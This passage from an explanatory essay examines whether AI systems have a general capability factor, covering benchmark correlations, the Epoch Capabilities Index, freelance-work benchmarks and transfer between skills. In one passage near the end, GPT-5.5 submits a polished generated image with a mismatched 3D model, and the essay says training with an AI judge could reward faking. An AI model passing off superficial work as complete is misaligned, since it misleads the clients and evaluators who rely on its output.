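Psychologists have argued for a century about whether the human general factor is a real capacity, such as mental speed, or a by-product of something else. Test scores might correlate because different tests draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities, or because abilities help one another to develop. Krakauer separates the statistical factor, which is well established, from the claim that a single thing in the mind causes it.

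For AI, release date is an obvious alternative explanation. Among children aged four to fourteen, taller ones know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age. Newer models likewise tend to be better at everything, since developers design them to be. Krakauer tested this by estimating each benchmark's trend in scores by release date, then analysing only how far each model was above or below that trend. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Release date therefore inflates the factor but doesn't account for most of it, at least among these 19 models.

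Another possible explanation is size. Kearns argues that the dominant factor is mainly a stand-in for the number of weights in a model. Size accounts for about 47% of the differences between models on that factor, but adjusting for it only reduces the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48, which leaves much of the agreement unexplained. Kearns also built a statistical model in which size influences several separate abilities, and the dominant factor split into three main ones with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. But a version that ignored size and assumed an S-shaped relationship between ability and score, instead of a straight line, produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The split is therefore weak evidence about size, though it shows how much the apparent strength of a general factor can depend on a technical assumption.

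Correlations could also come from shared commercial aims or shared training data, since most developers train on overlapping collections of internet text. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work to improve each one because customers want them all.

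In that analysis, the largest component accounts for only about half of the variance. A weaker second component, on which Anthropic's Claude models score highest, is associated with strong results on agent tasks and weak ones on vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had focused on agents that write software and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result. Experiments that train a model on one skill and then test it on others are a much better way to settle the question.

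### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer's title refers to a decline in the share of variance that the first component explains. Using four benchmarks, he found that it explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024, when developers began to release models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer warns that such small samples make his results provisional, and that four models and four tests are too few for his usual check against randomly shuffled data. A somewhat more reliable comparison, with five benchmarks and seven models in each period, shows a fall from 92% to 77% by September 2024. A second factor isn't distinguishable from chance in either period.

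He attributes the fall to specialisation, as developers stopped building models in the same way. He may be right, but tests also become less informative as models approach full marks. If every model scores between 90% and 95% on a test, much of the difference between them may be noise, which would weaken correlations even if the models had not specialised.

After Krakauer removed the common factor, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24 across all ten. He reads this as models gaining one skill at the expense of another, but much of the pattern probably results from how the leftover scores are calculated. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the common factor, so each model's leftover scores must add up to roughly zero. If the leftovers vary by similar amounts, their average correlation has to be about −0.25, even without any trade-off.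 It is more informative that competition mathematics still went together with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-known attempt to give each model a single score. Epoch AI needed it because a benchmark can no longer separate the best models once they get nearly everything right, and newer models are tested on harder benchmarks that were never run on older ones.

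The index assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

The curve of benchmark score against capability is S-shaped. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope α is 1, a model one unit below that difficulty scores 27% and a model two units above it scores 88%. A benchmark with a steep slope distinguishes sharply between models of similar capability, while one with a shallow slope covers a wider range of capabilities.

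A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that took both tests, much as two football teams in different leagues can be compared through common opponents. A model needs at least four benchmark results to receive an ECI. Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself, partly because developers may publish only their best results.

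The scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a convention, which Epoch AI set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Like IQ, the ECI summarises many tests with one number, but an IQ gives a person's place within a human population, and the ECI has no such reference group. The ECI also hides specialisation, so a system that is brilliant at one thing can get a low score. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for some fields, and a model with an ECI of 155 might do as well in mathematics as a typical model at 160.

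### Adding people to the scale

A single index of intelligence cannot rank people and AI models in an order that holds across all tests. Most people do almost perfectly on certain abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, whereas many models show the opposite pattern.

An extension of the ECI from late August 2026 rates every test-taker on four abilities instead of one. The four correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-and-answer tests. Each benchmark draws on them in different proportions, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The test-takers include nine human groups, ranging from average people to committees of experts.

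On scientific knowledge and reasoning, the best models ranked above every human group. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, experts in the relevant field averaged 81% and the best model scored about 95%. Skilled people from outside the field got 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing. This doesn't show that the models are better scientists, since such tests reward wide recall. On abstract puzzles, the best models had probably passed average people but were still behind experts. On long practical tasks, they were just reaching the level of a skilled generalist. People scored higher on the older question-and-answer tests, but only because nobody had run the newest models on most of them.

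The four-ability version is much better than a single index at predicting scores that its builders held back, but its details are unreliable. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and a typical test-taker has about six scores. At first, the calculation gave different answers each time it ran. To stabilize it, the builders had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. Even then, four runs out of ten placed the human groups differently from the rest. In those four, the best models had still not caught up with average people on abstract puzzles, but they were close to passing even the experts on long practical tasks.

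In a much smaller experiment, Haznitrama and colleagues compared how people and models fail. They gave ten models and eleven people a memory test in which they search boxes for hidden tokens without needlessly reopening any. People made some mistakes when they had to remember which boxes they had opened, and almost none when they could see a record. The models always had the record, yet several scored close to zero on a hard version with pictures. GPT-5's score on one picture version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information. Across the whole set of tests, only two of the ten models had trouble with the same versions as people did. So models may share a general factor that differs from the human one, and a human test can measure something different when a machine takes it.

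### The missing unit

Even a perfect ranking of models would not show how far apart they are. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure of AI has units that stay the same size across the scale, as degrees Celsius do. If one student answers six out of ten mathematics questions correctly and another answers four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but the scores don't show that the student is 50% better.

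Chess ratings avoid some of the problem because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning. A modern program may never lose to a person, however many games they play, but that doesn't make it infinitely better at chess. It wins partly by finding stronger moves and partly by not blundering.

Epoch AI describes the ECI's scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that those distances depend on the S-shaped curve fitted to the scores. A different curve could fit about as well and give different distances while leaving the order of the models almost unchanged. The method also assumes that the curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark, and without that assumption the data determine only that order. Test designers target whatever current models do badly, so a change in test design can look like a change in the pace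 of AI progress.

The choice of scale matters for any claim about acceleration. Suppose a quantity *x* doubles every year. Its logarithm rises in a straight line, and *x*/(1 + *x*) levels off as it approaches 1. All three measures rank machines in the same order, but the first shows exponential growth, the second steady progress and the third a plateau. An "explosion" of intelligence could therefore be partly a result of the scale chosen. Chalmers's version of the argument that drops the word "intelligence" is safer, because it can use a capacity with a natural unit, such as the time or money it takes to train a model to a fixed standard. If that time falls from a year to a month to a day, training has sped up regardless of how intelligence is measured.

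### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to the idea of a single scale of intelligence. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who argues that AI could become superhuman at many things without ever passing through a humanlike stage. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and no correct way to weigh them. If one formula gives a system a general intelligence score of 3.56, another equally reasonable formula will give it a very different score.

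Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman skill with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within the same field. Image-recognition programs, for example, can misidentify a picture after changes too small for a person to see. Critics have taken such failures as proof that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that people lack general intelligence. On their view, a system can make a ridiculous error without being unintelligent, and it may not be broadly capable even if it scores high on an IQ test.

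The objection works well against rankings of systems with mixed strengths, but less well against superintelligence in the usual sense, a system far better than people at virtually everything. If one system is at least as good as another at every task and better at some, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted, as long as each counts for something, so the comparison doesn't need a common scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not think such a system is impossible, but they expect people to keep outperforming machines at some things as long as the two have different designs. That is a prediction about what engineers will manage to build, and it doesn't follow from the lack of a single scale.

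A more practical reply is that an index can be useful even if it has no single cause. A consumer price index combines the prices of bread, rent and petrol, and economists can use it without believing that one force sets them all. An index is useful if it helps to predict something, and Krumdick and colleagues tested this with AI models. From a model's answers to only 16 well-chosen questions, they predicted its accuracy on 112 tasks it had not yet attempted, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. Other models had already attempted those tasks, so the researchers knew how hard the tasks were. Their method also used a few narrower abilities alongside the general one, and it did better than a version with only one ability. Their main analysis left out models that reason at length, though a small trial with one such model gave similar results.

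An index of this kind is reliable only while the pattern behind it holds. Someone choosing between two language models can use the ECI to guess which will be better at a new task, because both resemble the models that produced the pattern. It is a poor guide to how a model compares with a person, whose strengths follow a different pattern. It also can't show whether improving one ability on its own would improve the others. Students who are good at algebra tend to be good at history too, but teaching them more algebra wouldn't make them better at history.

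## Building general ability one skill at a time

A system could become generally capable even if learning one skill never helped it with another. Its developers could teach it algebra, then history, then bookkeeping, and so on until it could do most of what people do. Benchmark scores would still correlate, as they do in Epoch AI's "contingent" world. This approach would be difficult because people do a very large number of things.

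### How developers add a skill

Suppose a company wants its language model to settle insurance claims. Its staff first decide what counts as doing the job well. They may then gather examples, such as past claims and experienced adjusters' decisions on them, and train the model to produce similar decisions. Or they may build a practice environment, such as a simulated claims office with working software and invented customers and documents. The environment needs a scoring rule, perhaps one point for the correct payment and none for anything else. The model then attempts thousands of claims and improves by reinforcement learning.

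The new skill goes into the same weights that hold all the old ones, so training on claims can make the model worse at French or algebra. Developers therefore mix older material into the training and rerun older tests. Then they choose another activity and start again. They can also give users the skill without changing the weights, by connecting the model to a separate program, as when a chatbot passes a sum to a calculator.

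Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how much work this takes in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. Training on the public web gave language models far broader abilities than earlier programs, each of which might predict house prices or play one game. Progress became harder once developers had used nearly all the open text on the web. To make a model better at one programming language, or at a niche in healthcare or finance, researchers may have to find or generate a lot of text about it, then clean, deduplicate and paraphrase that text. Teaching a model to use a web browser can take even more work, because developers have to build many practice environments, called "RL gyms", that each cover a narrow set of tasks.

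In 2022, DeepMind made an early attempt at collecting skills by training a single neural network, Gato, on about 600 tasks. It could play many video games, label images, chat and operate a robot. Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, argued that the remaining obstacle to general intelligence was scale. Mike Loukides disagreed in O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?*, pointing out that Gato was generally worse at each task than a program built only for that task. He also asked how many tasks would be enough, thousands or millions, and whether anyone could list them.

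### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the classic objection to treating each new skill as progress towards general intelligence. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he described the field's record as "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" (quoted in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, 2018). He already saw signs of stagnation in translation, game playing, pattern recognition and problem solving. He later used Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's term "first-step fallacy" for the underlying assumption that researchers have been moving along a continuum with AI at the far end, so that any improvement, however trivial, brings them closer.

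His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Climbing brings the monkey slightly closer to the moon but can't take it the rest of the way, and knowing the height of the tree doesn't help anyone estimate how hard it is to build a rocket.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) updated the argument with examples from the decades since. One is IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which one account hailed as the first step of an AI revolution. Before Deep Blue, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had argued that winning at chess would require general intelligence. Engineers built a winning program without it by turning chess into a search through a branching tree of moves and replies, as Roitblat (2025) explains in *Some things to know about achieving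 artificial general intelligence*. That method is very good for chess but useless for holding a conversation.

Another of Mitchell's examples is Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM called it "a first step into cognitive systems", and one of the company's executives said it could read all the world's healthcare texts in seconds. But finding the short answer to a quiz question is very different from choosing a treatment for a patient with three illnesses, and IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022.

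Dreyfus thought the unexpected obstacle to AI progress was always common sense, and Mitchell agrees. People see, walk and talk without noticing how complicated these things are, so they give too much importance to chess and too little to crossing a crowded pavement. If that is right, developers could spend decades adding impressive skills to AI and still not give it the ones that every child has.

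### What language models changed

Mitchell's third example was GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020 and that one writer had called a step towards general intelligence. It turned out very differently from Deep Blue and Watson. OpenAI built the first version of ChatGPT on successors to GPT-3, whereas nobody built a chatbot by extending Deep Blue, and the leading models of 2026 still begin with the same kind of pretraining as GPT-3. Language models also now routinely carry on conversations, which Mitchell listed among the hardest things for machines. So a narrow success can be a real first step. But people praised GPT-3, Deep Blue and Watson in much the same way at the time, so the praise didn't help to distinguish them.

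Language models also made it easier to add a skill. IBM had to start almost from nothing when it moved from chess to quiz shows. A company that wants to automate insurance claims today starts with a model that can already read a claim, give a rough definition of a deductible and follow written instructions.

Part of the objection still holds. Roitblat argues that a correct answer doesn't show how a system solved a problem, since a method that works only on that test can produce the same answer as a general one. He illustrates this with an old puzzle about whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are cut off an eight-by-eight draughts board. A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works, but it would have to start again for a larger board. The better method is to notice that opposite corners have the same colour,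 so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, while every domino covers one of each. The dominoes therefore can't cover this board, and the same reasoning applies to every larger square board with an even number of squares on each side.

Roitblat's claim that current models can repeat such insights from the web but can't have new ones has not held up. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, and AI systems have proved several conjectures that mathematicians could not. He also complains that people still do most of the work, because they choose the problems, supply the data, design the network and decide what counts as success. This fairly describes how developers add skills, but it is an argument about independence more than breadth, since a system can use skills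 that people taught it, just as a surgeon does.

The first-step fallacy is therefore a good reason not to infer from a new skill how far a system is from general ability, but it doesn't show that collecting skills would fail. If a system could do everything on the list, objecting that the list was not a continuum would be pointless. The work needed to add the next skill is a better sign of progress than the number of skills. If the thousandth skill takes as much work as the tenth, the collection will grow only in proportion to the work developers put in. The system is probably acquiring something more general than the skills themselves if the work per skill keeps falling.

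### Many small improvements or a few insights

Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson pointed out that progress in most fields comes from many small improvements, most of them useful only in limited settings, and he expected the same of AI. He thought a capable system would need a huge stock of knowledge and methods, which many organisations would build and trade, so no single project would suddenly get far ahead of the others.

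Yudkowsky expected a small number of deep insights into how intelligence works to matter much more. He relied heavily on a comparison between people and chimpanzees. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a broadly similar design. Evolution never selected human ancestors for skill at building rockets, yet people have been to the moon. He thought they got there using a general ability that had evolved for other reasons, and that a project that found the equivalent for machines could advance very quickly.

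Hanson answered that the human advantage comes largely from culture. Language let people pass on what they discovered, so an engineer today uses the work of thousands of earlier ones. A person with the same brain who was raised alone in a forest would not build a rocket.

Language models partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. One fairly simple training method, predicting the next fragment of text, produced a broader range of abilities than decades of separate programs had, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But the method needed an enormous stock of human writing, which fits Hanson's point about culture. Developers' work after pretraining, at least as Ng describes it, also looks like Hanson's many small improvements.

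The engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether the skills need to be in one system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited job, such as translating a contract or designing a circuit. One service would develop new services. Together they could do anything a general intelligence could, without any single machine having broad goals of its own. Human society already works somewhat like this, since no one person knows everything needed to run a hospital.

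A hospital also needs people who notice when the surgeon's plan conflicts with the cardiologist's prescription, a job that doesn't belong neatly to either department. Coordination of this kind is the hardest part of Drexler's proposal. The collection of services amounts to general ability only if something can divide an unfamiliar problem into parts, choose a service for each and recognise when the results don't fit together. Whatever does this would need to be quite general itself.

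Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, says there is no such thing as general intelligence, because people are specialised too. He prefers "human-level AI" as a goal and thinks researchers still lack some fundamental concepts. Loukides, who reports LeCun's view, uses himself as an example of specialisation, since he plays chess and the piano but not golf or the violin. He would rather have a broad model with extra training in psychotherapy than a single model that does everything.

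Ng takes a position between these. He calls language models general, "but not that general", and notes that people adapt to a much wider range of tasks after reading far less. He doubts that the models will reach AGI within a few years, but he expects progress to stay rapid through piecemeal improvements, helped by the models' limited ability to generalise.

### What "most activities" could mean

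OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" can be measured by tasks, jobs or pay, and the choice greatly affects which systems qualify as AGI.

Counting tasks is the easiest way to reach a high figure, but the count depends on how finely someone divides the work. "Prepare the annual accounts" might be one task or forty. Counting whole jobs is much stricter, because a single missing ability can prevent a system from doing a job. Counting by pay gives more weight to better-paid work. Suppose nine projects pay $200 each and a tenth pays $5,000. A system that can do only the $200 projects completes 90% of the projects and earns 26% of the money.

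Anyone defining AGI also has to decide whether physical work counts. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, leaves it out in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, where he defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He acknowledges that this excludes dealing with other people and most actual jobs, since computer use is only one part of them. Even by this limited standard, he judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI in November 2026. Current systems would be much further from meeting a definition that included plumbing and nursing. However, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's statement that the model can control robots on some tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for.

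Which people the system is compared with matters just as much. The typical person can't draw up an architect's plan, mix a song or animate an advertisement. A system that did all three as well as a mediocre professional would outperform most people at each, but a client might still hire a better professional.

### How AI does on paid work

Until recently there was little direct evidence about this, because most benchmarks consisted of exam questions and short puzzles. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses freelance projects instead (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI developed it together. The projects come from 358 freelancers on Upwork and include 3D models, floor plans, videos, music, data analysis and web applications.

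Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, selected from an initial 550. It excludes projects that needed physical labour, direct contact with the client or a long wait to see the results. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and paid $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and three trained evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The main score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects for which most of the evaluators think a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

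In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5%. Failed projects often looked amateurish (46%) or were incomplete (36%), and some were both. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the 10 November ranking with 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 followed with 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%.

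The increase reflects changes to the test as well as better models. At the launch, each agent could spend at most $30 on a project. By July the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. Agents also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a separate AI critic that sent unsatisfactory work back for revision. These changes make the test more realistic, since a company that wanted the work done would use such tools, but they also mean that differences in scores aren't due to the models alone.

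A score of 41.3% is also more impressive than it may seem, because the agent competes with a different specialist on each project. Probably no single person could do 41% of the projects to a professional standard. Still, the agent failed on most of them, and the test doesn't measure its ability to do the kinds of work that the researchers excluded. Welingelichte Kringen reports that the hardest projects are those with many files that must be consistent with one another, such as a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side.

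OpenAI's benchmark GDPval covers more office work and less specialised software than the RLI. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built its tasks, which come from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) found that the best models were "approaching industry experts" in the quality of their work, in the same month that the best agent on the RLI scored 2.5%. The kind of work probably explains more of this gap than project length does, because the Center for AI Safety found that longer RLI projects were no harder for AI than shorter ones. Models could do some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game.

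The newest results on OpenAI's test are hard to compare with these. OpenAI reported no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed on 17 November, on GDPval v2, an internal version with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. The model scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

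Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both the RLI and GDPval to correlate with real usefulness. But they warn that because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, even very high scores would not mean AI could take over whole professions. Employees often have to work out what the task is, whom to ask about it and whether it is still worth doing.

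### Why an average can mislead

Imagine a job with ten steps, all of which have to go right. A system succeeds at nine of them 99% of the time and at the tenth only 50% of the time. Its average score is

(9 × 0.99 + 0.50)/10 = 94%,

but its chance of completing the whole job is

0.99⁹ × 0.50 = 46%.

The second figure assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. If they are linked, the chance that all of them succeed can be anywhere from 41%, if no two steps ever fail together, to 50%, the success rate of the weakest step.

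Improving what the system already does well hardly helps. If the nine strong steps became perfect, the whole job would still succeed only half the time. If the weak step rose to 99% instead, the average would rise by only five points, to 99%, but the success rate for the whole job would nearly double, to 90%. The result would be about the same if a human did the weak step without mistakes. This helps explain how AI can be extremely useful to people who check its work long before it can replace them. It also suggests why scores on whole projects can jump. Fable 5.1 had scored 17.9% on the RLI, less than half of Fable 5.2's score, and an improvement in one or two abilities that many projects share could produce a jump like that.

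Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and found a gap between partial and complete success. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. Hong (2026) then tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard for an employee, although the two in the title have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by contrast, advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards".

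Some newer tests give no credit for work that is nearly right. On Harvey LAB-AA, a set of legal assignments, one serious factual error, such as an invented citation, reduces the main score for that assignment to zero. On AA-AnalystAgent, which tests work with spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. A model that was right 91% of the time would get that score if every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent. An employer who needs the same answer every month would care more about the 62.5%.

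Mollick's trials of Fable 5.2 give an example of a weak step. He asked it for original research on entrepreneurship. It chose a question, found public data and estimated that new company registrations in Colorado rose by about 17% when the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. On a first reading, he thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it ran to 182 pages, because the model added an analysis for every criticism and never cut anything, and he judged it unpublishable in that form. Deciding what to leave out is a small part of research by most counts, but a paper can fail without it.

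### Rare cases

A system can also be excellent at an activity and still fail in rare circumstances. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million fully self-driving Teslas within a year. Seven years later Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gives over half a million driverless rides a week. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, about what 20,000 American drivers cover in a year. The analysis found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have.

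On 11 November 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had driven into a section closed for construction, and one had tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars continued to work on city streets.

Rare cases are hard to collect one at a time because there are so many kinds. Suppose a million kinds of odd situation exist and each arises once in a billion miles. A car would meet one every 1,000 miles on average. Yet 270 million miles of driving would include only about a quarter of the kinds, so most later odd situations would be of a new kind. Human drivers haven't practised them all either, but they can usually work out what a row of cones and a parked police car mean, even on a road they have never seen. Collecting skills therefore requires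 some ability to generalise within each activity, even if skill at one activity never helps with another.

### Who would build all the training?

People could not build a separate practice environment for everything they do. For ordinary paid work, the job may be smaller than it sounds. The US government's occupational database, O*NET, lists about 19,000 tasks. If an environment for each cost $1 million, the total would be $19 billion, which the largest AI companies could afford. But the list is much too coarse, since one entry can include hundreds of variations, and it leaves out family life, friendship and hobbies. New tasks also appear every year, so people building every environment by hand would probably never finish.

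AI systems may be able to build much of the training themselves. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes FrontierML, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can use money to produce better models (Clark 2026, *Import AI 481*). For each of 21 tasks, an agent gets a description, a few sample questions, 12 hours on a computer and $10, $50 or $200 to spend. It can buy data and computing time, choose a design, train a model and submit it for testing. Stronger agents reliably got better results when they had more money. In 28% of the runs, the agent added newly trained parts to an existing model or trained a new one from scratch. This is an early form of Drexler's service for developing new services. At $200 a skill, 19,000 skills would cost less than $4 million.

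The comparison is too favourable, because people had already chosen the 21 tasks and decided how to score them. For many kinds of work, a reliable scoring rule is the hardest part to build. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, which it adjusted until the average score for four older models matched the human verdicts. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly exaggerated how good the newer ones were.

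In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and produce realistic pictures of the result. It submitted an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a crude 3D model that didn't match. An evaluator could catch this only by inspecting the 3D file, and current agents are poor at using 3D software. If a developer had used an AI judge to score practice attempts, training could have made the model better at faking the pictures.

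## Does learning one skill improve others?

Learning skills one at a time would take much less training if each new skill also improved some of the others. A model that had learned to settle insurance claims might then need little extra training to check tax returns. Transfer is a change in performance on one task caused by training on another. It is positive if performance improves, zero if it stays the same and negative if it gets worse. Researchers usually call it forgetting when a model loses an ability it already had.

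A simple measure is

transfer ratio = (gain on the untrained task) / (gain on the trained task).

Suppose training on algebra raises a model's algebra score from 40% to 60%, a gain of 20 points. If its physics score rises from 50% to 55%, the ratio of the physics gain to the algebra gain is 5/20 = 0.25. If its history score stays at 70%, the ratio for history is 0, and if its French score falls from 80% to 76%, the ratio for French is −0.2. The average over the three untrained subjects is about 0.02, which hides the gain in physics and the loss in French.

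### Why predicting text builds shared skills

Pretraining is the best reason to expect positive transfer. A model that can add times is better at predicting what follows "the train leaves at 9:40 and takes 35 minutes, so it arrives at". The same ability helps with recipes, laboratory notes and detective stories. Because a network has a limited number of weights, training tends to favour one procedure that works in all of these over a separate rule for each. Reading a table or following an argument step by step is useful in even more kinds of text.

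Epoch AI says that when language models were first being scaled up, training on fairly uncurated web text let them overtake specialised programs at many language tasks. By contrast, specialised programs generally beat DeepMind's Gato, which was trained on many tasks, so there was little sign that learning one task helped it with others.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which the researchers controlled every stage of training. They found that reinforcement learning could get a model to apply a way of reasoning to problems set in a different context, but only if pretraining had included at least a little material from that context.

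### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

The no-free-lunch theorem for learning, which David Wolpert proved in 1996, seems to rule out general learners. It states that no learning method does better than any other if one averages performance on new cases over every possible task.

Suppose, for example, that a task consists of 100 yes-or-no questions and a learner has seen the answers to 99. Two possible tasks fit those answers, one in which the last answer is yes and one in which it is no. Any prediction is right for one task and wrong for the other. The same reasoning works for any number of unseen questions, so every method averages 50% on them across all the possible tasks, the same as a coin toss.

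But almost all of these tasks have no pattern. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and fewer than 2⁵¹ descriptions that are at most 50 bits long. So fewer than one task in 500 trillion has a description half as long as its list of answers. The theorem weights every task equally, so tasks with no pattern get nearly all the weight.

The tasks people care about come from a world in which objects fall, prices add up and most sentences are grammatical. A method that relies on such regularities can do well at a huge range of these tasks. It does worse on tasks that break the regularities, but hardly anyone needs those done. The theorem applies to human brains too, yet people learn both chess and cooking. It rules out a learner that is good at every conceivable task, but not one that is good at everything people do. Only experiments can show how much any two useful tasks have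 in common.

### How later training spreads or causes forgetting

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, use a simplified mathematical model to describe how training on one task can affect others. The system first chooses a strategy, such as algebra or exhaustive search, and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes the strategies that earn rewards more likely and squeezes out the rest. In the limiting case, if *S* is the set of strategies that survive, the new probability of each one is

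p_new(*z*) = p_old(*z*) / (sum of p_old over *S*).

Suppose a model tries strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and training rewards only A and B. C disappears, A rises to 50/80 = 62.5% and B to 37.5%. The model then applies the same mix of strategies to a different problem. If only A works there, training has raised the model's chance of choosing a workable strategy from 50% to 62.5%. If only C works, training has lowered that chance from 20% to zero. The same shift in probabilities can therefore produce transfer on one task and forgetting on another, without the model learning any new strategy.

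Results from real models are less clear-cut. Cheng, Huang and colleagues started with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open Alibaba model with 14 billion weights that had only been pretrained, and compared it before and after training on maths. The average number of strategies it used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original. The original might have tried some of these strategies if given more attempts.

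*Gym-V* (2026), a study of visual tasks, similarly attributes its worst cases of negative transfer to a "default strategy" the model had learned in training, which suited the tasks it practised but was wrong for the new ones.

### Training on mathematics alone

Researchers often use maths for these experiments because a program can check the answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems. One version learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers, and the other learned to imitate a larger model's solutions. The table gives average scores, in per cent.

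| Tests | Before training | After reinforcement | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, programming, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Other language tasks (such as following instructions) | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

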